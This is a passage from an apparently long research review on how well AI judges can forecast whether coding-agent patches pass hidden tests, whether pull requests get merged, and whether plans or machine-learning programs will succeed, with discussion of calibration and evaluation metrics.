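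Faulty labels complicate this study as well. Another model checked the 55 wrong patches and concluded that for 32 of them, the issue did not require the behaviour that the stricter test required. Without those 32, Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches. Across all settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they had described the defect that the test checks but decided that it did not matter. So forecasting test results depends on guessing what the tests will require as well as on understanding the code. Shen and colleagues did not have a person confirm these classifications.

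Tests that an agent chooses for itself are weak evidence that its code will pass hidden tests, so letting a judge run code may not be enough to make its forecasts accurate. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B in which the agent's own check passed at some point. In about half of them, the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, but 28% of those patches still failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other tests from the project or only a script of its own, 40% failed.

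*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in several stages, reports even weaker results. In stages where some attempts ended with the agent's own tests passing and others with them failing, 52.9% of the attempts that passed their own tests also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that failed their own. This is partly because the hidden tests call the new code by particular names, while an agent's own tests use the names the agent chose, so a mismatch doesn't make them fail. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests could not be compiled, mostly because the agent had left out a name they used or given a function the wrong inputs or outputs.

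## Can models predict whether a pull request will be merged?

Hidden tests apply the same checks to every patch for a task, but whether a pull request is merged depends on the people who maintain the project. They may turn down a working patch because it is hard to read, because someone else has already fixed the problem, or because they don't want the feature. They may also never answer. Anyone forecasting a merge therefore has to predict what the maintainers will do as well as judge the code.

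### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much the two outcomes differ. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

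The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divides the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the merge rate was only a third to a half of the pass rate. Even if a judge predicted test results perfectly, its forecasts would be far too high as estimates of the chance of a merge.

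Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, faults that the maintainers caught and the tests missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of passing review, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first comments. Some of these patches would have been merged in practice after a revision. The review was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked its own tests.

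The 68% figure also suggests that reviewers' inconsistency limits how accurate any forecast can be. Maintainers had once accepted all 47 of those patches, but they rejected about a third on a second reading. The artificial conditions, with old issues and no automated checks to consult, probably explain part of the difference. But the reviewers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were close calls. Another reviewer, or the same one on another day, might have decided differently, and a judge could not predict that from the patch.

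### What happens to agents' pull requests

Most of the evidence on real pull requests comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that five coding agents made on GitHub. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 of them from 2,807 fairly popular projects. When the data were collected, 71.5% had been merged, 21.6% had been closed without being merged and 6.9% were still open.

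The base rate depends on how researchers count requests that are still open, since their outcome is unknown. Leaving the open requests out of Nachuma and Zibran's sample raises the merge rate from 71.5% to 77%. The choice matters much more for some agents. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026), which covers only requests to fix faults, reports that 22% of those from GitHub Copilot were still open. Copilot's merge rate is 42% if the open requests count as failures and 54% if they are left out, and it would be 64% if maintainers eventually merged them all. A judge could therefore look overconfident or underconfident on the same requests, depending on how the open ones are counted.

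Merge rates differ widely between agents and between samples, even among requests that maintainers have decided on. The table gives rates calculated from the counts in three studies of AIDev data. The first column covers the fixes studied by Alam and colleagues. The second comes from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), which included only requests that a person had commented on, in very popular projects. The third comes from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which covered Python projects.

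| Agent | Fixes | Requests with human comments | Python projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 85% | 71% | 90% |
| Cursor | 77% | 71% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 73% | 61% | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 59% | 69% |
| Devin | 44% | 54% | 38% |
| All five | 71% | 63% | 77% |

Cursor's merge rate is 77% in one sample and 54% in another, so a forecaster whose average prediction was right for the first would be 23 points too high for the second. The pull requests also date from 2025 or earlier, and the models behind these agents have changed since.

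Many rejections have little to do with the code. Alam and colleagues read 326 fixes that were closed without being merged and assigned each a main reason. The most common, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18.1% and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. Together with build and deployment failures, these technical causes made up 39%. Another 9.2% were closed for inactivity, 8.0% addressed an issue that no longer mattered, and 4.6% were never reviewed.

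Peralta and colleagues reached a similar figure using a different method. They examined 353 rejected pull requests and found clear evidence that the agent had failed in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected because of the project's workflow, for example as duplicates, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Some of that last group may have been bad code that a maintainer closed without comment, so 35.7% is a lower bound on the share of rejections caused by agent failure.

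The reasons for rejection also differ by agent. In Alam and colleagues' sample, Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 pull requests that failed tests, while Devin accounted for 27 of the 30 that lapsed through inactivity. A forecaster trained on Codex's rejections would learn mainly about faulty code, which would help little in predicting Devin's rejections.

A merge is also an imperfect sign of success. Of 364 merged requests that Peralta and colleagues examined, 15.4% needed a reviewer's help. The agent revised its work after feedback in half of these, and a reviewer added changes directly in the other half. In all these cases, the merged version differed from the one a judge would have seen when the request was opened.

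The account that submits a pull request is often the one that merges it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared AIDev's agent requests with 6,618 human ones and found that this was true of 77.5% of merged agent requests and 57.6% of merged human requests. Some agents work through their user's account, so in many of these cases a developer probably asked an agent for a change, looked it over and accepted it. The median decision times reported by Nachuma and Zibran, less than an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot, are consistent with this. A merge by the user shows that the user was satisfied, but it is weak evidence that an independent reviewer would have approved the code.

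### Statistical models and the information they use

Yoshioka and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 64 features of each request. On agent requests it reached an AUROC of 0.960 and a Brier score of 0.073. If 71.5% of requests are merged, always forecasting that rate would give a Brier score of 0.204, so the model appears to forecast merges extremely well.

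Most of this performance comes from information that nobody has when a request is opened. The most important feature by far was whether the same account submitted and merged the request, which multiplied the odds of a merge by about 5,400. Nobody knows in advance who will merge a request, and an unmerged request has no merging account, so this feature nearly reveals the outcome. The model also used the number of reviews and comments, which accumulate later, and it counted open requests as unmerged. These choices are reasonable for explaining past merges, as Yoshioka and colleagues set out to do, but the scores do not show how well anyone could forecast new ones.

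Before coding agents, Dey and Mockus (2020) pointed out in *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?* that a pull request's age and number of comments grow after submission, so a model that relies on them will treat new requests unfairly. Their model predicted whether a request would be accepted within a month, so a request still open after a month counts as not accepted. According to Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, this model's AUROC was 0.94 with all its features and 0.77 without those that change after submission.

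Pansuriya and colleagues gave their own models only information visible when a pull request is opened, including the length of the title and description, the number of lines and files changed, the project's popularity and the time of day. The models did not analyse what the code does. The best of them, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), had an AUROC of 0.676 on a mixture of human and agent requests.

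Pansuriya and colleagues put more emphasis on the model's F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted requests that really were merged, with recall, the share of merged requests that the model accepted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In this sample, 92% of requests were merged, so a rule that always predicts a merge has an F1 score of 0.957. The random forest also predicted a merge almost every time. Its precision and recall imply that, in a set of 1,000 requests, it would correctly identify about three of the 82 that were not merged.

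The AUROC of 0.676 is more informative because it shows that the model's scores contained some information about whether requests would be merged, even though its yes-or-no predictions reflected little of it. The AUROC fell to 0.609 when the sample contained equal numbers of human and agent requests, so part of the original performance may have come from telling the two groups apart. Pansuriya and colleagues report no Brier score or calibration error for these models and caution against treating their outputs as perfectly calibrated probabilities.

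### A critic trained on real use

A model that reads everything an agent did should have an advantage over one that counts the words in a title. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, using conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each of which begins with a user's message and ends when the agent declares the work finished.

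Only 9,750 segments (6%) could be linked to a pull request with a known outcome, merged or not. The outcome is also a crude label, because every segment that contributed to a pull request gets the same one, even if later work replaced what the agent wrote in that segment.

Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore devised a second measure, code survival, which is the share of a segment's code that remains in the final version of the pull request. They search the agent's records for the commits (saved sets of changes) that it made during the segment, and match each added or modified line against the final version by file, type of change and text. For a segment *s* with commits *C_s*,

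$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final version}}{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{all lines of } c}$$

If a segment produced a 40-line commit with 30 lines remaining and a 10-line commit with none remaining, its survival is 30/50, or 0.6. Segments whose commits cannot be identified with confidence get no survival label, which leaves 5,349 labelled segments (4%).

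To learn from the other segments, the team listed 24 behavioural features and had OpenAI's o3 model annotate every segment with them, without showing it the outcomes. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the user, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine concern the user's next message, including its overall tone and any request to undo the work. The last two record technical failures, one for those the agent caused and one for those it did not.

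The critic is a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with extra outputs for the features and for success. It reads the record of a segment, and some versions learn to predict both the features and success. For comparison, the team trained other critics on success alone, or only on 4,238 agent runs from SWE-Gym, a benchmark that measures success by running tests. They tested the critics on held-out segments, 1,547 with merge labels and 1,083 with survival labels.

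| Target | Training | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Benchmark only | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| | Real use, success only | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| | Real use, success and features | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Survival | Benchmark only | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| | Real use, success only | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| | With features, predicting the exact share | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
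| | With features, success = at least half survives | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| | With features, success = all survives | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The critics trained only on the benchmark did no better than guessing at predicting merges (AUROC 0.48) or survival (0.45). The same training gave an AUROC of 0.59 on SWE-bench, so what the critics learned about passing tests did not carry over to real use.

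The behavioural features suggest why. On both SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, runs that left the work incomplete succeeded 21 percentage points less often than other runs. In real use, segments that left the work incomplete succeeded one point more often than others, but the difference was not significant. Segments in which the agent kept repeating a failed action succeeded 6 points more often. One likely explanation is that users can ask for whatever is missing in their next message, so a pull request can be merged despite a poor segment. The feature most clearly linked to failure in real use was a user's request to remove or undo the work, which was associated with a 13-point lower success rate.

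Training on real outcomes raised the best AUROC to 0.64 for merges and 0.69 for survival. Adding the features lowered the AUROC for merges from 0.64 to 0.58. For survival, it raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.69 when only complete survival counted as success, but lowered it under the other two definitions. The 0.69 is the best of several attempts, so it may somewhat overstate how well survival can be predicted. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures, and the 1,547 test segments come from only 386 conversations, so they provide less evidence than 1,547 independent segments would.

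Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that survival is a better training signal than merges, based on critics that used the features and scored 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges. Without the features, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. Each critic was also scored on its own target, so the comparison may only show that survival is easier to predict.

The merge critics with a recall of 1.00 rejected almost nothing at the threshold used. They accepted practically every segment whose request was merged. Their precision of 0.75 is about what they would get by accepting every segment, because about 75% of the test segments came from merged requests. Accepting everything would also give an F1 of about 0.86, as high as any merge critic achieved.

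The best survival critic is more selective. Out of 100 test segments, about 54 count as successes and 46 as failures. The critic would accept about 47 of the successes, but also about 31 of the failures, or two thirds of them. This is still a real improvement over accepting everything.

None of these numbers measures calibration. A critic that gave every segment a 75% chance of a merge would have the same precision and recall as one that gave every segment 99%. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the scores of the critic with features "better-calibrated" because a user who stops at the first attempt with a high enough score needs fewer attempts, but they report no calibration error or Brier score.

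The critic's 0.64 for merges is slightly below the 0.676 that Pansuriya and colleagues got from titles, sizes and project statistics. The samples differ too much to rank the two methods, and the critic had a harder task because it judged one segment of work that might change before the merge decision. Still, there is no sign yet that reading the agent's whole record gives a large advantage.

### Prompted judges

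No published study seems to have asked a prompted model for the probability of a merge and then checked its calibration. The closest is *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which covers pull requests to a library of mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. All 15,895 pull request versions in the collection had already passed the automated checks. The question was whether maintainers would merge a version as it stood, so a version that its contributor later revised counts as not ready, even if maintainers eventually merged the pull request.

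Xie and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, on 500 pull request versions that were merged and 500 that were not. Codex could read the project, the request's description and automated diagnostics, but not the reviewers' comments. It approved 92% of the merged versions but correctly rejected only 12% of the unmerged ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, returned a usable answer in only 56% of cases under the same conditions.

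The models also scored how ready each version was. Xie and colleagues used these scores to calculate AUROCs, which for a smaller open model from the DeepSeek family were 0.41 from the code alone and 0.51 with the diagnostics. Readiness scores are ratings of the work, so they would need to be converted into probabilities before anyone could check their calibration.

A language-model judge at Meta also had trouble recognising bad work. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studied this judge, which assesses code changes by an agent that tries to make software run faster. On 43 recent changes, it approved 12 of the 20 that Meta's engineers merged and rejected 11 of the 23 that were abandoned, which is barely better than chance. The team then had a language model rewrite the judge's prompt using past outcomes. The new version approved 18 of the 20 merged changes but rejected only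 12 of the 23 abandoned ones. The paper calls this process calibration, but the judge gives verdicts, and the study tested no probabilities. The team had also used 26 of the 43 changes to choose the final prompt. On the other 17, the new version approved all 8 merged changes and rejected 5 of the 9 abandoned ones.

Results on abandoned changes are weak partly because the code often does not show why a change was abandoned. Shahidi and colleagues gave a model each change together with its outcome and asked it to explain the outcome from the change alone, or to abstain if it could not. It abstained on 5.5% of merged changes, 32% of those abandoned as drafts and 60% of those abandoned after review. Reviewers' comments gave a reason for 57 of the changes abandoned after review, but only 27 of those reasons were problems visible in the change. The others included duplicates, superseded work and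 an automatic clean-up of old requests. A judge that sees only the code cannot predict which changes such events will affect. It can only allow for how often they happen, so even a flawless patch should rarely get a forecast close to 100%.

Unlike a forecast of a test result, a merge forecast can influence its own outcome. If the people deciding on a change see that a judge rated it poorly, they may abandon it for that reason, making the judge appear right. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this because Meta's team eventually saw the original judge's verdicts. They found that 36 of the 43 changes dated from before the verdicts became part of the workflow, and that the new prompt's advantage was slightly larger on those 36 than on the full set.

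## Can models predict whether a plan will work when it is carried out?

Unlike a patch, which is finished code, a plan only describes actions that nobody has taken yet. To forecast whether it will work, a judge has to predict what each action will do and what situation the next one will start from. Suppose a plan for booking a train ticket tells an agent to select the cheapest fare and then choose a seat. Both instructions look sensible, so a judge that reads each step on its own will miss that the plan fails if the website doesn't offer a choice of seats at that fare.

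### How small risks add up

If the steps of a plan succeed or fail independently, and step *i* succeeds with probability *p_i*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

$$P(\text{plan works}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). A judge could correctly find each step very likely to work and wrongly conclude that the plan is too. If it gave the plan a 95% chance, its forecast would be about 35 percentage points too high.

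| Chance that each step succeeds | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps can give a poor forecast for the whole plan even if each probability is only slightly wrong. If a judge gives each of ten steps a 99% chance of success when the true figure is 95%, it will forecast a 90% chance that the plan succeeds instead of 60%.

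Real steps are rarely independent. If all the failures have one common cause, such as a website being down, ten steps with a 5% failure rate each could all succeed 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, all ten succeed 50% of the time. Retries matter even more, since an agent that notices each failure and gets a second, equally good attempt at every step would complete all ten about 97.5% of the time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) notes that, with enough resources, an agent that can act as it goes never has a harder task than one that must write the whole plan first, because it can always write the plan first and then follow it. A judge therefore needs to know whether the agent will follow the plan rigidly or adapt it.

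Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove a general limit on how fast such errors can grow. They consider a process with *H* stages whose result receives a score between 0 and 1. A model predicts each stage from the one before and then scores the predicted result. Let ε be the largest error in the probability it gives to any event at any stage, and let ε_eval be its largest error in scoring a result. Then

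$$|\text{predicted score} - \text{true expected score}| \le \min(1, H\varepsilon) + \varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$$

With ten stages, an ε of 0.05 and perfect scoring, the prediction can be off by at most 0.5. The actual error may be smaller, since errors at different stages may cancel. The bound covers both overestimates and underestimates, so it doesn't imply that judges will be optimistic.

### Plans that a program can check

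Researchers can study plan judgement most cleanly in formal planning, where the rules of the environment are complete and explicit. A common test is Blocksworld, in which a hand has to rearrange blocks on a table. Each action has preconditions and effects. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards, the hand is holding the block. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the final arrangement meets the goal. A program called VAL checks this by following the actions in order. The actions have no random effects, so a judge that tracked the blocks perfectly would only need forecasts of 0% and 100%.

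*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could check plans in place of VAL. GPT-4 assessed 500 plans in Blocksworld and 500 in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names, such as "succumb" for an action and "pain" for a condition it requires. In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 tasks of each type and revised each plan until a checker accepted it or the attempts ran out. The checker was either GPT-4 itself or VAL.

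| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 as a judge of plans** | | |
| Invalid plans accepted | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) |
| Valid plans rejected | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) |
| AUROC of its verdicts | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| **Tasks solved by GPT-4** | | |
| First plan, no checker | 40% | 4% |
| Revised plans, GPT-4 as checker | 55% | 0% |
| Revised plans, VAL names the first error | 87% | 8% |
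| 15 separate attempts, VAL picks a valid one | 68% | 9% |

The AUROCs, which are not in the paper, follow from the error rates above them. For Blocksworld, 0.83 is better than any result for judges of patches, although the plans are short and the rules are simple. (The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 71.8% for Blocksworld, but the error counts imply 82.4%, and it is unclear which figure is right.)

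In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every plan. Its accuracy was 79.6%, while rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. Only the names had changed from ordinary Blocksworld, so GPT-4 must have relied on familiar words there at least as much as on the stated rules. GPT-4 was far too pessimistic about the renamed plans, which shows that language models do not always judge plans too optimistically.

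An external checker helped much more than self-checking. GPT-4 solved 87% of Blocksworld tasks when VAL reported the first error, compared with 55% when it checked its own plans. Even without feedback, GPT-4 solved 68% when it made 15 separate attempts and VAL picked out a valid one. Stechly and colleagues concluded that language models are better used to propose plans than to verify them.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) disputed this in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They gave the judge more exact instructions. For every action, it had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the new state before moving on. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3%. The rate was 91.5% when VAL did the checking, so the model was nearly as useful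 a checker as VAL. The model also matched VAL as a checker on a version of Mystery Blocksworld, although fewer than 40% of those tasks were solved with either one.

The team then tested the prompt with parts of the instructions removed, on tasks with three to seven blocks. The full prompt raised the share of solved tasks from 56% to 80%. Without the formal rules of Blocksworld, the share was 74%, and without the three-step procedure as well, it was 64%. A prompt that only asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning reached 57.5%, barely above the original 56%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the judge simulate the plan one action at a time.

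False acceptance was still the most frequent error, and false rejection was very rare. The procedure contributes to this imbalance. Planning continues until the judge accepts a plan or ten rounds have passed, so wrong approvals accumulate. We can also learn little about calibration from these experiments, because the judge gave verdicts rather than probabilities. In some runs, Bohnet and colleagues collected five verdicts on each plan but used only the majority, although the share of approvals could have served as a rough probability.

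Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier that were not trained to reason at length before answering. Newer models write much better plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tests models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving them one attempt per task and checking each plan with VAL. A model has to keep track of the state to write a valid plan, so these models can probably validate plans better than GPT-4 could. But success at writing plans doesn't directly measure the ability to validate them, because a model writing a plan can choose steps whose effects are easy to follow, while a judge must follow whatever steps the plan contains.

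A search found no plan-validation scores for the leading reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a benchmark with 130 plan-validation questions, but it tests only open models with at most 27 billion parameters. It is therefore unknown how much better the strongest current models are at spotting a faulty plan, or whether their stated probabilities would be calibrated.

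### Machine-learning programs judged before they run

A program that trains a machine-learning model resembles a plan in that, even when the code is complete, its value depends on how training goes on a particular dataset. Running the program can take up to nine hours, and an agent that could predict the result would save most of that time.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, built a test of such predictions from 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The tasks include classifying images, ranking text and predicting values from tables. All the programs had run successfully, so their test scores were known. The team paired programs written for the same task, leaving out pairs whose scores were too close to show which program was better, and ended up with 18,438 pairs.

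For each pair, a judge reads the task description, both programs and a report on the data, then picks the program it predicts will get the better test score and states its confidence. To produce the report, GPT-5.1 writes a script that summarises the data, a person checks the output, and GPT-5.1 explains what the output means. For instance, if only 8.5% of the examples are positive, the report includes a warning that simple accuracy would be a poor measure.

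DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. Always picking the more complex program would have been right in 50.8%. In a separate analysis, DeepSeek's accuracy was 56.7% without the data report, 61.3% with it, and 56.8% with a report about unrelated data, so the improvement came from information about the data and not just from a longer prompt.

Agents normally compare programs by running them and calculating validation scores on data held out from training. The program with the better validation score had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. Zheng and colleagues interpret this figure as an upper limit on the accuracy of predictions made without running the programs.

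Lee and colleagues exceeded that ceiling on part of the same collection. They started with Kev-9B, an open "typed decision model" that takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Kev-9B is built on the language model Qwen3.5-9B, and its developer had trained it for general decision-making rather than for comparing these programs. Lee and colleagues trained it further on 5,000 pairs with known winners and called the result ForeCritic.

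| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 53.1% |
| Kev-9B | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |
| Validation scores, after running both programs | 72.2% |
| ForeCritic | 79.4% |

The figures come from sets of pairs that only partly overlap, so small differences between the figures mean little. ForeCritic's lead over the prompted models is much too large to be a result of using different pairs.

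ForeCritic could exceed the supposed ceiling because it had learned from test scores. Validation scores predict test scores imperfectly, and a model trained on thousands of test results for the same 26 tasks can learn which kinds of program do well on them. Removing the data report lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 points, which suggests that it had already learned much of what it needed about those tasks.

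Lee and colleagues also prove that imagining how a program would run cannot add information about which program will win, because everything in the imagined run comes from the code and the task description, which the judge already has. But the proof is about the best possible judge, and an actual judge may still need to reason to use that information. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek was right 61.3% of the time with reasoning and 55.9% when it answered directly.

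### Confidence in the better program

Kev-9B's average confidence in its choices was 0.89, but only 54.5% of them were correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.345, compared with 0.025 for ForeCritic, but the training improved calibration by less than this difference suggests.

The researchers also applied temperature scaling to Kev-9B, a form of recalibration that divides the log-odds of every forecast by the same number *T*:

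$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

They fitted *T* on 250 separate pairs with known outcomes and got 12.29, which lowers a confidence of 0.89 to 0.54 and one of 0.99 to 0.59. This reduced Kev-9B's ECE to 0.025, the same as ForeCritic's, without changing any of its choices.

Training mainly improved discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates correct choices from incorrect ones. After scaling, Kev-9B's confidence never exceeded 0.6, so it could not identify any choices an agent could safely rely on. ForeCritic's confidence exceeded 0.9 for 38% of the pairs, and 95% of those choices were correct.

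This contrast does not show how ForeCritic compares with an ordinary prompted judge, because Kev-9B is a specialised model and Lee and colleagues give no calibration errors for GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Zheng and colleagues describe DeepSeek's confidence as well calibrated because its accuracy rose with its confidence, but good calibration also requires confidence to match accuracy. A judge that was right 55% of the time at 80% confidence and 65% of the time at 95% confidence would be overconfident, even though its accuracy rose with its confidence.

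### From pairs to single forecasts

All 26 tasks appeared in ForeCritic's training, and many of the test pairs included a program it had seen in another pair. Its accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 pairs in which both programs were new. The evidence that its skill carries over to new tasks is weak. The researchers tested it on 91 pairs from ten tasks in a different collection, though one of those tasks had also been in the training data. ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of its judgements and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without reasoning, in 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the researchers swapped the order of the two programs, ForeCritic changed its choice in 22 of the 91 pairs.

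Comparing two programs also avoids much of the difficulty of forecasting success. One program in every pair must win, so the base rate is always 50% and the judge doesn't have to estimate it. Every program in the collection had run successfully, so no judge had to predict whether a program would crash. Kev-9B was overconfident in its choices, but a judge can be far too sure that one program is better without being optimistic about either of them.

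The option more likely to win can be the worse choice. Lee and colleagues give the example of a program that always scores 0.60 and another that scores 0.61 with a probability of 51% and otherwise scores 0. The second program's average score is 0.31, but a perfectly calibrated forecast would give it a 51% chance of winning. An agent that chose it on that basis would gain 0.01 about half the time and lose 0.60 the rest of the time.

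Choosing among more programs is harder too. When Zheng and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rank five programs, it put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They regard this as a failure to extend beyond pairs, but the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was about the same for five programs (0.22) as for two (0.24). DeepSeek was weak at telling good programs from bad in both cases, and the longer list made this more obvious.

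A paired comparison could serve as a forecast of success if one program's score were already known. For example, the probability that a new program beats one that scored 0.80 is the probability that it scores above 0.80. ForeCritic's calibration on such questions would need a separate test, because agents mostly ask about new programs meant to improve on a good one, and the pairs in the collection were not chosen to reflect this.

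### Websites, robots and simulated worlds

On websites and in physical environments, nobody has a complete list of the rules, and the same plan may work for one agent and fail for another. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) separates planning from execution by giving web agents an accurate plan written by people and measuring how well they carry it out. One language model checks whether the agent achieved each subgoal, and another judges the whole task from the record of actions and the final webpage.

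These are judgements of completed runs. A judge that can see a confirmation page has evidence that no forecaster could have had, so its accuracy reveals little about how well it could have assessed the plan beforehand. Using such verdicts as outcomes in a study of forecasts would also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were if the judge and the forecaster tended to make the same mistakes.

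Some systems estimate success in advance, but they usually rely on a trained predictor. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model proposes a sequence of skills for a robot, and a separate method predicts the probability that those skills will succeed in that order. In one version, the language model writes the whole sequence first. Another version assesses several options for the next skill and multiplies the language model's score for each option by that option's predicted feasibility, so an action that sounds right but is physically impossible gets a low rating.

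*HERAKLES* (2025) describes an agent in which a language model sets subgoals and a separate part of the system carries them out. A second copy of the language model, with an additional output, learns from recent outcomes to predict whether a subgoal will succeed from the current state. It has to keep updating its forecasts because the part that carries out the subgoals is also learning. Researchers have also trained agents to forecast their own episodes in simulated household and shopping environments such as ALFWorld and WebShop.

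One search covering web, computer-use and household tasks found no study that recorded prompted judges' probabilities before a plan was carried out and compared them with the results, though a single search could easily have missed one. Until one is found, we have no measurement of how overconfident prompted judges are about plans in these settings. The results from Blocksworld are a poor substitute because the judges there had the complete rules.

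## Does more reasoning, or seeing more of the work, improve the forecast?

Some judges of plans did better when they reasoned first. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better machine-learning program more often with reasoning than without, and Gemini 1.5 Pro checked Blocksworld plans far better when it wrote out the state after every action. Both results concern choices and verdicts, so they don't show whether reasoning improves forecasts. A judge can reach more correct verdicts and still state probabilities that are much too high.

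### What counts as more reasoning

People use "more reasoning" to mean at least three things. One is a longer chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. Users can request this text, forbid it or, with many models, set a token budget for it. Another is a reasoning model, which developers have trained to write long chains of thought in which it tries alternatives, checks its steps and backtracks. A third is a judge that investigates with tools, for example by opening files or running code.

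Longer reasoning may help a judge find a flaw that it would otherwise have missed, but only tools give it information beyond the task description and the patch. In the Open Library task, the patch failed because of a function in another file of the project, and a judge had to open that file to find the problem.

Reasoning can also make a forecast worse. A language model continues from what it has already written, so if its reasoning starts with "this looks right", it may go on to list only reasons why the patch is right and base its probability on that one-sided case.

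A chain of thought can also push probabilities towards 0 or 1. Suppose that 70% of a group of patches pass, and that a judge answering directly gives each of them 0.7. Its Brier score is 0.21. Now suppose the judge reasons before answering but finds nothing useful, so its conclusions are unrelated to which patches pass. It gives 0.99 to the 70% it concludes are correct and 0.01 to the rest. Its average forecast is still about 0.70, but its Brier score worsens to 0.41. If the reasoning had found the real flaws, the same extreme forecasts would have had an almost perfect score, close to 0.

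### Forecasts made without reasoning

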